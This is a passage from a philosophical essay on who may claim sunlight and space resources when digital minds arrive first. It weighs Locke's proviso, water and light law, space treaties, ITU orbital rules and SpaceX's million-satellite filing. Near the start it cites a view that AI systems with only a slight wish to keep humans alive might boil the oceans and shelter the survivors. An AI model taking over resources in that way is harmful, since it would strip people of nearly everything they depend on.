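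John Clark Levin disagrees with part of Redwood's view. He thinks humans would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively as a side effect of industry. He expects either few deaths or extinction. The outcome also depends on whether humans keep any power. A reader commenting on *On Eating the Sun*, a post about dismantling the Sun, argues that under any vaguely democratic system, many people would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies and having children.

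This dispute is about what superintelligences would do, and a superintelligence need not be a digital mind, since it might have no interests that matter morally. But Yudkowsky's point that a tiny share of an enormous total can still be enormous applies to moral arguments too. If a human body runs on 100 watts and a digital mind needs 1/120 of that, Earth's sunlight could sustain about 200 quadrillion digital minds. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being can't ignore them just because the rest of the Sun's light could sustain two billion times as many. So humans who want to keep Earth's sunlight need a claim to it that greater numbers of digital minds don't easily override, because it isn't enough to argue that they use only a tiny share of the Sun's light.

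### Why present use might deserve protection

Reliance is the most obvious ground for such a claim. A farmer has taken on debts and planned her life on the assumption that the Sun will keep shining. Losing its light would ruin her plans, while people who would have used the zone in fifty years can still make others. But reliance alone can't be enough, since the first baker relied on her customers and still had no claim to keep them. Humans could also easily abuse this ground by scattering cheap equipment over every asteroid they could reach, coming to depend on it, and then objecting to any newcomer. And with time, reliance would favor the digital minds. After fifty years in the zone, they would depend on its light at least as much as farmers depend on theirs, while the arriving humans would never have had it.

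People's reliance on a resource better supports a duty to warn them and give them time to adjust. A town with twenty years' notice could replace its solar panels with nuclear power, though farmers would find it much harder to replace daylight.

Survival is a stronger reason to protect the resources people already use. Dimming sunlight enough to destroy harvests kills people, and most views that allow first claims make some exception for people who would otherwise die. But that exception applies equally to resources people don't yet use but would have needed to survive. If the town would have needed power from the zone to survive a hard winter, survival supports its claim to the zone as much as it supports a farmer's claim to daylight. The exception also doesn't protect current uses that aren't needed for survival, such as solar panels that only heat a swimming pool.

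A guarantee of survival may protect humans less than they expect. Redwood points out that AI systems with only a slight wish to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter. The survivors would lose nearly everything they had used sunlight for. Digital minds may also need energy to survive. If someone can store a digital mind and restart it later without loss, an energy shortage would delay it but kill a human. That would be a reason to give humans priority in an emergency, but only if stopping and restarting a digital mind does it no serious harm.

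Humans might also claim sunlight on the basis of labor they have already spent. The farmer cleared and plowed her field, and collectors that block its sunlight make that work worthless. But she worked on the soil, not the light. Even if her work gave her a claim to the light that falls on her crops, most of Earth's sunlight falls on oceans, deserts and forests that nobody farms. Locke thought that land left wholly to nature was rightly called waste because it yielded almost nothing of value, and a digital mind could say the same about the light that falls there.

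Bailey and Thorseth (2017), in *Value and growth*, argue that this picture of nature is out of date. They think Locke's theory depends on land continuing to produce abundantly, which requires ecosystems that no single owner controls, so damaging those ecosystems harms other people's property. A fisherman depends on plankton that grow in open water nobody has worked on. If we count this as use, humans already use much of the light that falls on wild places. But the argument then rests on their dependence on the ecosystem rather than their labor.

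A fourth argument is that someone who has used a thing for long enough, without wronging anyone, gains a right to go on using it, whether or not she needs it or has worked on it. Woollard already treats an unclaimed resource as the victim's if the victim is obviously using it. The fourth argument would also protect the digital minds once they had used the zone for long enough, so much depends on how long that is and how much a user gains a right to.

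### Water in the American West and light in England

Courts have had to answer both questions about ordinary resources, as in American water law and the English right to light. Neither concerns digital minds, so applying them to space is only an analogy.

In the dry western states, miners and farmers had to carry water far from the stream, and courts adopted a rule called prior appropriation. Whoever diverts water and puts it to a beneficial use, such as irrigation, acquires a right to that amount. Priority depends on when the use began, and owning the river bank doesn't affect it. In a dry year, the holder of the oldest right takes their full amount before the next holder gets any.

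Under this rule, farmers would have a far older right to Earth's sunlight than any digital mind. Digital minds who collected light closer to the Sun would be like newcomers who dig a ditch upstream, and would have to let the farmers' light through. If digital minds claimed a resource first, they would have the older right, and humans could take only what was left.

But the rule also limits the first comer's right to the amount they put to use. If 90 digital minds use 900 units of light and then double their numbers, the extra 900 units count as a new use with a later date. Copying would therefore help them against humans who hadn't arrived yet, but not against humans who had started using the rest of the light in the meantime.

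Western states also forbid the holder of an old right to change how he uses the water if the change harms other users, including later ones. Suppose a farmer takes 100 units from a river, his crops consume 50, and the other 50 seep back into the river, where a newer farm downstream uses them. If he sells his right to a city in another valley, he can generally transfer only the 50 units his crops consumed. If the digital minds left gaps in their swarm and humans built collectors behind the gaps, a similar rule would forbid the digital minds to close them. This is a useful compromise because the first comer keeps its place, but people who have come to depend on what it leaves over don't lose everything when its plans change.

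English law gives more limited protection. Under the Prescription Act 1832, the owner of a building whose windows have received light for twenty years without interruption can acquire a right to light. The House of Lords confirmed in *Colls v Home and Colonial Stores* (1904) that this right covers only enough light for the ordinary use of the building, so a neighbor may block some of the light she used to get without wronging her.

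In English law, the right to light gained by long use belongs to buildings, so a greenhouse can acquire it but a wheat field can't. In *Allen v Greenwood* (1979), the Court of Appeal protected the light that the owners of a greenhouse needed to grow plants, and left open whether solar heating should get the same protection. Courts in the United States have mostly refused to recognize such a right. But in *Prah v. Maretti* (1982), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let the owner of a solar-heated house sue a neighbor whose planned house would shade his collectors. The trial court then had to decide whether the neighbor's conduct was unreasonable, weighing both sides' interests.

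Under the English standard, the result in the shading case depends heavily on what the light is for. Nobody would notice a 1% dimming in a living room, so it would not be a wrong by the standard of ordinary rooms. But the same dimming might change the climate enough to make a farmer's crops fail. If humans have a right to enough light, it should be enough for harvests, so very little dimming would be acceptable.

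English law also lets an owner stop her neighbor from gaining the right. Under the Rights of Light Act 1959, she can register a notice that has the same legal effect as putting up a screen. Humans who couldn't reach the zone might similarly file a formal objection every few years, which would keep the digital minds from gaining a right through long use. It wouldn't stop the digital minds from gaining one under the western rule, where the right begins with the first use.

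### Fallow fields, reserves and plans

A farmer who rests her field every third year is still using it, because the rest restores the soil. Digital minds could not claim the sunlight on the field that year on the grounds that she had no crop. If she left for good, her claim would lapse, as water rights do when their holders abandon them. It is harder to say when a pause becomes abandonment. Many western US states end a water right after a set number of years without use. The number is arbitrary, but it lets everyone know when a claim will lapse. For humans in space, the period might have to be long, since a single voyage or construction project could take a decade.

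Reserves are harder to classify as used or unused. A town might keep a second set of solar panels that it switches on only in hard winters. Shading them would harm the town even in a year when it didn't need them, because they serve much like insurance. But if something could count as a reserve without any use at all, humans could declare the whole solar system their reserve and keep digital minds out of it forever.

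American law has accepted some unused reserves. In *Winters v. United States* (1908), the Supreme Court held that when the United States and Native American tribes set up the Fort Belknap reservation in Montana, they implicitly reserved enough water for it. Settlers who began irrigating after that, but before the reservation used all its water, had to give way. International rules similarly reserve some orbital slots for countries that have launched nothing. Such reserves protect people who would otherwise lose out only because others had the equipment sooner, as humans would in the first-claim case. But the reservation's claim rested on an agreement and on the needs of people living there, so it supports a reserve of a size that humans can justify, not one that covers whatever they might someday want.

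Plans raise the same difficulty. Narveson allowed that stopping people might count as interfering with them once they intend to do something, even before they start doing it. If intention were enough, anyone could gain priority over a zone just by intending to use it. Colorado's water law requires more. Someone who takes a real first step towards using water can date his right from that step, even if no water flows for years, but he has to keep working on the project with reasonable diligence and regularly prove to a court that he has. Courts have rejected claims from people who only wanted to hold water for unnamed future buyers.

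By this standard, a human agency with a half-built collector would have a claim to a place in the zone, but one with only a plan would not. In the exclusion case, the humans would have the older claim if they launched before the digital minds had built anything, although the digital minds got there first. The rule seems sensible, but it favors whoever can take diligent first steps on many projects at once, as a population of digital minds could by copying its engineers.

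### The finder of a rare medicine

In the first-claim case as described so far, humans had taken no steps to use the zone, but they would have used it fifty years later. Nozick discussed a similar case. Someone finds a substance in an out-of-the-way place, discovers that it treats a disease, and appropriates the whole supply. He makes nobody worse off, because if he hadn't come across it, nobody would have had it. But as time passes, it becomes more likely that someone else would have found it. Nozick thought that this might limit the finder's property rights, such as his power to leave the substance to his heirs. Similarly, he thought patents should last about as long as it would have taken someone else to make the invention independently.

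On this view, the digital minds' right to the zone starts strong and weakens over time. Suppose that without them, humans would have had a 20% chance of using the zone by year 30, a 50% chance by year 50 and a 90% chance by year 80, and that the zone would have been worth 70 units a year to humans. Nozick gave no formula, but if the digital minds pay in proportion to these chances, they owe humans 14 units in year 30, 35 in year 50 and 63 in year 80. Their debt then grows gradually instead of jumping from nothing to the full amount in a day, and they still get the full reward for reaching the zone decades early.

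Nozick's example of a limit, on bequests, works because finders die, but a digital mind might never die and so never leave anything to anyone. The limit would have to run from a date, as a patent's does. It is also hard to know what humans would have done otherwise. Once digital minds hold a zone, humans may stop building spacecraft for it, and the digital minds could then point to the lack of spacecraft as evidence that humans would never have come. A fixed term, agreed before anyone claims a zone, would remove the temptation to argue this way, although it would sometimes be too long and sometimes too short.

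### People not yet born

Many of the humans who would have used the zone fifty years later are not yet born when the digital minds claim it. Most theorists count them among the "others" whom Locke's proviso protects, but it is unclear whether Locke did. Benditt (2015), in *Private Land Ownership and Its Limitations*, says Locke doesn't discuss future generations. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* suggests that he probably had his contemporaries in mind, because a seventeenth-century writer couldn't foresee how one generation's overuse might damage later ones. Bailey and Thorseth think his remarks on harm, the common good and later generations still support a limit on what any one person may do to nature. Even if Locke never considered the matter, his reason for the proviso seems to cover later people, because a drained river leaves people without water whether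 or not they were alive when it was drained.

Clark Wolf argues in *Contemporary property rights, Lockean provisos, and the interests of future generations* (1995) that future people's interests should sometimes come before the claims of present owners. Most libertarians disagree. As Wolf reports in *Intergenerational Justice*, they hold that people who don't exist can't have property rights now, and that it would be wrong to restrict present owners merely to benefit future people. Some add that future people will do well anyway, because markets reward owners for preserving scarce things and inventors for finding substitutes.

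Wolf (1996), in *Markets, Justice, and the Interests of Future Generations*, tests the argument from markets with a two-person economy. Adam and Eve own fields that produce manna and forests that produce wood. Each year they trade until neither can gain without the other losing. They could overwork their land, which would make them richer for ninety years and then leave almost nothing. Each year's trades would still be efficient, so efficiency alone doesn't show that a collapse is coming. Wolf suggests that we could be sure self-interest would lead Adam and Eve to protect the land if we assumed that they expect to be there when it fails and care almost as much about the distant future as about the present. Humans can't meet the first condition because they die.

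Digital minds might meet both conditions. A digital mind that expected to run for thousands of years would have reason not to wreck its zone, which is an argument for letting digital minds own things that short-lived owners would ruin. But it would be preserving the zone for itself, and humans born later would benefit only if it let them in or sold them power.

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem raises a deeper difficulty. Who comes into existence depends on small accidents, such as which people meet and when they conceive a child. If digital minds claim the zone, the news changes what people do, and soon different children are born. After a century or so, perhaps nobody alive would have existed if the digital minds had left the zone alone. Suppose Lena is one of these people, and is poorer than the people who would have lived if the zone had stayed open. We can't say the claim made her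 worse off, because without it she would never have existed. Ruth, who was twenty at the time of the claim, can still complain that it harmed her, but her great-grandchildren apparently can't.

This reasoning implies that digital minds would harm more people by keeping their claim secret for decades than by making it public. A secret claim would change fewer lives, so more of the people it impoverished would have existed anyway. A public claim would leave future people just as poor, but they would be different people. The reasoning therefore seems flawed.

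Wolf argues that future people can be victims, using a case from Joel Feinberg much like Steiner and Vallentyne's time bomb. A man hides a bomb in a kindergarten, and it goes off six years later. Wolf notes that we could, with some strain, imagine that the children it kills would never have existed if he hadn't hidden it. They would still seem to be his victims. But the children have a right not to be killed, whatever they would otherwise have had, while people who grow up without access to a zone near the Sun may have had no right to it. The example shows that an act can wrong people who exist because of it, but we still need to know what future people are entitled to.

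Wolf (1996) starts from the minimal answer that it is wrong to deprive future people unnecessarily of the means to meet their basic needs. We can apply this without asking who else might have existed, because we only need to check whether the people who do exist can feed and house themselves. On this view, Lena would have a complaint if she were destitute, but not if she were merely less rich than other people would have been in her place.

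Another answer is to compare whole outcomes instead of individuals. A future in which people live badly is worse than one in which the same number of people live well, even if nobody would exist in both. This explains why impoverishing future humans is bad, but it could also weaken the case of humans who want to resist the digital minds. The comparison has to include the digital minds who live in the zone, and 120 million of them may outweigh a million humans.

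*Wrongful Harm to Future Generations* (2008) concludes that nobody has yet solved the non-identity problem satisfactorily and recommends caution in the meantime, which for climate change means treating the damage to future people as a wrongful harm. The same caution would apply to dimming the Earth, where a mistake could ruin harvests for centuries. The case for caution seems weaker for an empty zone, because leaving it empty might deprive digital minds of lives or energy, and if they matter morally, that loss deserves caution too.

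In the exclusion case, humans may be able to avoid the problem. Lena already exists when she arrives at the zone, so if the digital minds keep her out, she is worse off than if they had let her in, and this comparison doesn't depend on who would have been born. She is complaining about being excluded today, not about the claim made a century ago. This argument doesn't work for ore that the digital minds used up before she was born, since nobody can let her use it now.

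Dennis (2014) argues in *Property Rights, Future Generations and the Destruction and Degradation of Natural Resources* that future generations are as entitled to natural resources as we are. Anyone who destroys or degrades these resources must therefore compensate later generations with goods that will be equally useful to them in living a good life. If digital minds dismantled an asteroid, they could pay into a trust fund for whoever was alive when humans would have mined it, without needing to know who would have been born if they had left it alone.

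## Orbits and lunar sunlight under existing rules

Space comes closer to the first-claim case than anything on Earth. Nobody owns Earth's orbits or the sunlit ridges at the Moon's poles, and a few states and companies can reach them long before everyone else. Governments have been making rules for this situation since the 1960s. They wrote these rules for states and companies, not for digital minds, and legal rules aren't necessarily fair. But states with very different prospects in space had to agree on many of these rules, so they show what latecomers have asked for and how much of it they got.

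### The Outer Space Treaty

More than a hundred states, including all the major space powers, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article I lets every state explore and use outer space without discrimination, but requires that this be for the benefit of all countries. Article II bans "national appropriation" of any part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. So no state has the power to end the others' liberty to use space by claiming part of it. Vallentyne thought that first claimants had to defend a second-order rule giving them that power, and in space, states have adopted a rule that denies it.

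Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, launching an object into space doesn't change who owns it, but the owner gains no title to the place the object occupies.

Under Articles I and II, latecomers can complain that someone has claimed a zone and shut them out, even if they had no plans for it and are no worse off. They can't complain merely because it is crowded. If a state claimed the zone near the Sun for its digital minds, it would breach the treaty on the day of the claim, even if no human wanted to go there for another fifty years. If the digital minds only filled the zone with collectors, whether that was a breach would depend on how we read Article II. It may mean only that using a place never makes it yours. Or it may mean that some uses are so complete that they amount to appropriation, in which case a swarm that left no room would break the rule even if no one claimed the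 zone.

Article IX also requires states to act in space with "due regard" to the corresponding interests of other parties. If a state has reason to believe that its plans, or those of its nationals, might interfere harmfully with other states' activities in space, it must consult those states before going ahead. A state that fears interference may also ask for consultations. The treaty doesn't name a court to settle the dispute or require anyone to abandon a project if the talks fail.

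The duty to consult protects activities, and humans in the first-claim case have no activities in the zone. "Due regard" might cover their interest in going there later, but no court has decided this. The duty to consult also doesn't clearly help the farmers in the shading case, because farming isn't an activity in space. They would do better under the Liability Convention of 1972, which makes a launching state pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if it was not at fault. The drafters were thinking of falling wreckage, so a claim for a harvest ruined by shade would be new. Still, the law comes much closer to treating the farmers as harmed than to treating humans who arrive at the zone late as harmed.

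All these rights and duties belong to states. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorize and supervise them. A firm that ran digital minds near the Sun would therefore need some government's permission. The treaty does not provide for a digital mind acting on its own behalf, though one might perhaps count as cargo.

### A telescope on a sunlit peak

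The Moon's axis is almost upright relative to the Sun, so a few crater rims and ridges near its poles stay in sunlight for most of the year. They are called "peaks of eternal light", though none is lit all the time. They are valuable because a base needs steady power and dark craters nearby probably contain ice. In "The Peaks of Eternal Light" (2016), the astronomer Martin Elvis, the philosopher Tony Milligan and the political scientist Alanna Krolikowski put the total area of the peaks at about one square kilometer, out of the Moon's 38 million.

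Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski imagined a state placing a telescope on one of the peaks to study the Sun. The telescope works only if nobody disturbs it, so the state asks everyone else to stay away from the peak. It doesn't claim to own the peak, and its purpose is scientific, but it has shut everyone else out of some of the scarcest sunlight on the Moon. They thought this would amount to appropriation in practice, and that a state could do it with existing technology.

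Article IX's rule against harmful interference seems to make things worse for the latecomer. When the telescope landed, nobody else was active on the peak, so it interfered with no one. A second mission that lands beside it does interfere, and its state has to consult the telescope's owner first. Article XII requires states to open their stations and equipment on the Moon to visitors from other states, on a reciprocal basis and with notice, but it doesn't give those visitors a right to put up solar panels.

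The latecomer could still argue that the telescope appropriates the peak by occupying it. The strength of that argument depends partly on how long the occupation lasts. If the telescope worked for five years and nobody replaced it, the latecomer would have waited five years, and everyone would have learned something about the Sun. If the owner kept replacing it, the owner would effectively own the peak.

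Digital minds could use the same method near the Sun by putting delicate instruments in the best places and asking others to keep their distance, without claiming any territory. The Lockean proviso would apply to this if it covers use as well as ownership, but the treaty would not apply on the narrow reading of Article II.

### Minerals, ice and safety zones

People have argued for decades about two gaps in Article II, one concerning private owners and the other concerning things taken out of the ground. *Star Wars* (2025), a report from the left-wing British think tank Common Wealth, traces both arguments.

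Rand Simberg of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, has proposed reading the treaty's ban on *national* appropriation as not applying to private appropriation. Common Wealth gives the usual answer, that private property needs a state to guarantee it. A government that enforced a company's title to part of the Moon would be deciding who could enter that part, which looks like national appropriation by "other means". This answer seems right for land, but it would be less effective against digital minds that belonged to no state and had enough power to guard a zone themselves. The treaty doesn't bind them, and on Simberg's reading it doesn't cover their kind of claim.

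In 2015 the United States passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which entitles American citizens to own and sell the resources they extract in space. Congress stated in the act that the United States does not thereby claim sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017 that excludes orbital positions and radio frequencies. Supporters compare owning extracted resources to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch although nobody owns the sea.

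The United States and the Soviet Union both treated the lunar rocks they brought home as their own, and few people objected, so Common Wealth oversimplifies when it says that lawyers until recently took the treaty to forbid appropriating resources as well as territory. But those rocks amounted to a few hundred kilograms for scientists, far less than an industry would take. Fishing is also an imperfect comparison, because fish breed and a modest catch this year takes little from next year's crews, while ice that built up in a polar crater over billions of years won't come back.

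These laws don't treat latecomers as harmed. Whoever extracts the ice first owns it and owes nothing to anyone who later finds the crater empty. This is close to Rothbard's position, except that the miner never owns the site. Under such a law, digital minds could take apart an asteroid and own every ton they removed without ever owning the asteroid itself.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 is much more favorable to latecomers. It makes the Moon and its natural resources the "common heritage of mankind", and it also covers the rest of the solar system except the Earth. Nobody may own resources in place. When mining is about to become feasible, the parties are supposed to set up an international regime to manage it and share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that contributed to the exploration. The parties must also pay due regard to the interests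 of future generations. Under these rules, if others keep all the proceeds, a country that arrives late, or never arrives, loses something that is partly its own. This resembles the left-libertarian view, although the benefits are shared among states and the shares don't have to be equal.

The United States and almost all other spacefaring countries have stayed out of the Moon Agreement. The L5 Society, an American group that campaigned for space colonies, helped to defeat it in the United States in 1980. Common Wealth counted seventeen parties in 2025, after Saudi Arabia had left. So the agreement is not evidence that the countries best placed to make first claims think they owe a share to the rest.

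The Artemis Accords are political commitments that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020 and many other states have since joined. The signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. They also plan to set up "safety zones" around their operations, where other missions should coordinate with them to avoid harmful interference. A zone should be temporary, match the size of the operation and respect everyone's free access to all areas of the Moon, which is milder than Common Wealth's description of these as zones of exclusion. On a wide plain, coordinating would be a small burden for latecomers. On a peak a few hundred meters long, one zone could cover all the sunlit ground, and a latecomer would be expected to negotiate with whoever got there first. The accords provide no compensation for the latecomer if the negotiations fail.

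### Radio frequencies and orbital slots

The rules with the longest record of dealing with latecomers concern radio. Satellites that use the same frequencies interfere with each other if they are too close together, so states coordinate through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The problem is worst in the geostationary orbit, a ring about 36,000 km above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above the same spot and ground antennas can point at it without moving.

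In most frequency bands, the ITU's rule is first come, first served. A government files details of a planned satellite, and later filers must coordinate with that government to avoid causing interference. The filing lapses if nobody brings the satellite into use within seven years. Since 2019, operators of large fleets in lower orbits have also had to have a tenth of the fleet in orbit two years after the seven-year period ends, half after five years and all of it after seven. If they miss a deadline, the ITU reduces the recorded size of the fleet. As in western water law, the first claimant keeps priority only for what it uses.

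Under this rule, latecomers have to work around the earlier satellite and can't demand payment, but they don't have to work around a plan that nobody carries out. The deadlines exist because governments filed for far more satellites than they meant to launch. Rich countries weren't the only ones to take advantage. In the late 1980s the small Pacific kingdom of Tonga filed for sixteen positions in the geostationary orbit, got several of them and offered them for lease. Like Cohen's character who claims land that only someone else can manage, Tonga could profit from the orbit without being able to build anything there.

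Most developing countries moved more slowly and worried that the best positions would be gone before they could launch anything. At conferences in the 1970s and 1980s, they won a partial exception. In certain bands, the ITU's plans set aside capacity for every member state, even those with no satellite or prospect of one. Under the ITU's constitution, orbits and frequencies are limited natural resources to which countries should have equitable access.

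These reserved positions are the clearest case in existing law of protecting people from others' first claims on something they have never used. A country doesn't have to show that it relied on its position or would have launched by a particular date. But the protection gives each country only a small minimum, as Risse's theory does, and leaves the rest of the orbit to whoever files first. If humans had a similar guarantee near the Sun, digital minds could fill most of the zone but would have to keep some free for humans, who might never use it.

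In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, a group of equatorial states including Colombia, Kenya and Indonesia claimed sovereignty over the stretches of the geostationary orbit above their territories. They argued that the orbit is a natural resource of the countries below it because the Earth's gravity creates it, and that the Outer Space Treaty never defined where outer space begins. Under their claim, anyone who wanted to put a satellite there would need their permission. Other states rejected the claim, largely because it conflicted with Article II of the treaty.

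The declaration treated latecomers that had launched nothing as owners of the orbit, and states that already had satellites there as intruders. The reasoning was weak, since gravity holds satellites in every orbit, and countries to the north and south contribute to it too. If the claim had succeeded, people in countries far from the equator would have been worse off than under the rule it was meant to correct. If humans argued that the Sun's light belongs to the beings who evolved under it, their argument would have the same fault, since where a being comes from seems to have little to do with how much of a star it may use.

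The ITU allocates radio frequencies and the orbital positions that go with them, but not room in space or sunlight, so its system has a large gap in how it covers collectors. A satellite that sends its data by laser needs hardly any radio spectrum, so its operator gains little priority from the ITU but also faces few of its limits.

### A million satellites for AI computing

In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites that would work as data centers for AI. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), they would fly at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km and communicate mainly by laser. SpaceX called the plan a first step towards a civilization that can harness the Sun's full power.

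In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX says these satellites would provide AI computing for consumers, businesses and billions of users. Nobody has proposed giving the software that runs there any claim to the sunlight. The plan is relevant because the collectors, the orbits and the complaints from others would be much the same if the satellites served digital minds instead.

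A million satellites would not significantly shade farmland. Even if each had 1,000 square meters of panels, together they would cover 1,000 square kilometers, less than a thousandth of one percent of the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun.

Among the objectors, astronomers are most like those farmers, because they already use a dark night sky that nobody owns, and bright satellites spoil it. The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to deny the application, and SpaceX replied that it aimed to make the satellites too faint to see with the naked eye.

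Viasat (2026), a satellite company with licenses in the same frequency band, complained as an existing user. It argued that large fleets already take up lines of sight that smaller operators need, while a company with thousands of satellites can always switch to another satellite. It also worried about wreckage. SpaceX had promised to keep each satellite's chance of hitting a large object below one in a thousand, and Viasat pointed out that a million satellites at that limit would have a thousand collisions. That figure is an upper limit, since SpaceX promised to stay below the one-in-a-thousand rate and expects its satellites to maneuver to avoid collisions. But it shows how a rule that is strict enough for a small fleet can be far too lax for a huge one. Viasat added that a satellite that fails above 700 km will probably stay in orbit for centuries. Unlike crowding, which ends when the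 first user leaves, wreckage can spoil an orbit for people born long afterwards.

Amazon Leo (2026), Amazon's satellite internet business, objected mostly on behalf of future users of orbit, including itself. It argued that SpaceX had no realistic plan and wanted to "warehouse" orbits, holding them without using them. The world launched 4,526 satellites in 2025, so launching a million at that rate would take more than 220 years. Meanwhile, it said, everyone else would have to plan around a fleet that might never exist, and SpaceX would become the "de facto gatekeeper to space". Amazon Leo also noted that SpaceX wanted to be excused from the FCC's deployment deadlines and the bonds operators forfeit for missing them. The FCC created both to stop companies from holding orbits they had no firm commitment to use.

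Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, asked the FCC to state in the license that it gave no right to particular orbital shells. SpaceX called this a truism and said it wanted no exclusive rights to any orbit and had never claimed priority over later systems. It accused Amazon of spending years asking the FCC to keep others away from Amazon's satellites. It also calculated that its own fleet would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km up, leaving room for several rivals of similar size.

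The arithmetic is correct, but the share of volume is a poor measure of how scarce the good places are. By SpaceX's measure, a telescope that took over every peak of eternal light would use only one part in 38 million of the Moon's surface. In the layout SpaceX offered as an example, about half the satellites travel in 44 rings, on orbits that keep a steady angle to the Sun and can stay in sunlight nearly all the time. They would follow one another about 4 km apart, so two would pass any point on a ring every second. Similar rings could be placed at other altitudes, so SpaceX may be right that several such fleets would fit. The first few rivals would then be in something like the plenty case, but later companies might not be.

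The FCC approved the plan on November 25, 2026, and rejected the petitions against it. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all of them by 2040, or it loses the authorization, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). These deadlines fall seven, nine, twelve and fourteen years after the approval, matching the ITU's intervals for large fleets. They are generous compared with Amazon's, which gave it six years from its 2020 license to launch half of its 3,232 satellites. Amazon had 212 in orbit in March 2026, according to Via Satellite (2026), and had asked for more time.

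The approval covers only the satellites' backup radio links, as TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* explains, and SpaceX must avoid harmful interference with other operators. The FCC has accepted SpaceX's plan for limiting debris only below 600 km. Every satellite in the example layout flies above 680 km, so SpaceX needs further approval to build anything like it. The FCC also dismissed environmental objections as outside its authority, according to KIOS's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). A coalition represented by the legal group Earthjustice had petitioned the FCC to stop licensing orbital data centers until it reviewed their environmental effects.

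The fleet may never be built. KIOS quotes the astrophysicist Adam Becker, who calls the plan "a fantasy", partly because getting rid of heat in a vacuum is hard. SpaceX expects to begin as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*, and Blue Origin is waiting for a decision on its own orbital data centers.

The FCC's conditions address only one harm to latecomers, which occurs when a company holds orbits without using them. If SpaceX meets its deadlines, it will owe nothing to the companies that find the best rings full. It won't own the rings, but it won't need to, because nobody else can put a satellite where one already is. Digital minds that collected light near the Sun under a similar license would have everything they wanted from a first claim except the right to hold the place without using it.

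### Locke in orbit

Some writers turn to Locke because they find the law too weak. Mocrei-Rebrean (2022), in *The Lockean Proviso and Orbital Sustainability*, points to an unresolved tension in the Outer Space Treaty, which treats space as belonging to everyone but also allows free enterprise there. States can track debris and even identify who caused it, but they can't effectively force one another to pay. He therefore looks for moral reasons to conserve the orbital environment and finds one in Locke's requirement to leave enough and as good for others, which a user who litters an orbit fails to meet.

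On this reading, debris harms latecomers even if nobody has claimed to own an orbit. He considers remedying this with a Pigouvian tax, which charges polluters for the damage they do to others, but concedes that nobody can really estimate the long-run cost of debris. The tax would also go to a government, so latecomers would remain worse off than the proviso allows unless the government spent the money on them or on removing debris.

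Mocrei-Rebrean compares a satellite to a merchant ship crossing international waters. This suits a single satellite better than a fleet, because a ship leaves its lane free behind it, while a ring of 11,000 satellites keeps occupying its orbit. He also compares orbits to a river basin that states manage for present and future generations, which seems to fit a fleet better.

In a 2022 paper for the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, Rebecca Lowe proposed a way to allocate land on the Moon. She accepts that a long history of injustice, beginning with colonial dispossession, has tainted property on Earth, and sees space as a chance to start again on a morally justified basis. As Common Wealth summarizes her proposal, an international committee would rent plots of lunar land for limited periods to entrepreneurs who could show they were able to improve them. Nobody would own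 a plot permanently, so latecomers could compete for it when the term ended. This meets the objection that a strict proviso rules out all permanent property in scarce things. Under such a scheme, digital minds could rent the zone near the Sun for fifty years and then bid against the humans who arrived. But the digital minds would probably outbid the humans every time, and the humans would gain nothing unless they received the rent or the committee reserved some plots for them.

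Milligan's work raises a difficulty for anyone who relies on there being plenty left. In 2019 he and Elvis argued that people should develop no more than one eighth of the solar system's resources and leave the rest as wilderness. They assumed economic growth of 3.5% a year, which doubles the economy every twenty years. At that rate, the economy would take some four centuries to use an eighth, but only sixty more years to use everything, because three doublings turn an eighth into the whole. A population of digital minds that doubled every year would take three years to go from an eighth to everything. Each new claim might leave enough and as good for others until almost the end, and little would be left by the time anyone noticed that this had changed.

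Common Wealth opposes bringing private property into space. It expects companies to take Earth's ownership structures with them, which would give a few people control of what everyone now holds in common and increase inequality on Earth. It wants the left to defend space's status as a commons under the treaty. Its forecast of who would profit from private mining is plausible, since few countries and fewer companies can reach space.

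But the treaty only gives everyone access, and Common Wealth goes too far in calling that common ownership. Only the Moon Agreement entitles those who don't go to space to a share of what others take, and the countries that launch rockets have not joined it. A company with a million satellites, or a population of digital minds with a billion, could follow every rule of the commons, claim no territory, and still take nearly all the sunlight within reach. To protect latecomers, the rules would have to limit how much anyone may use or make heavy users pay.
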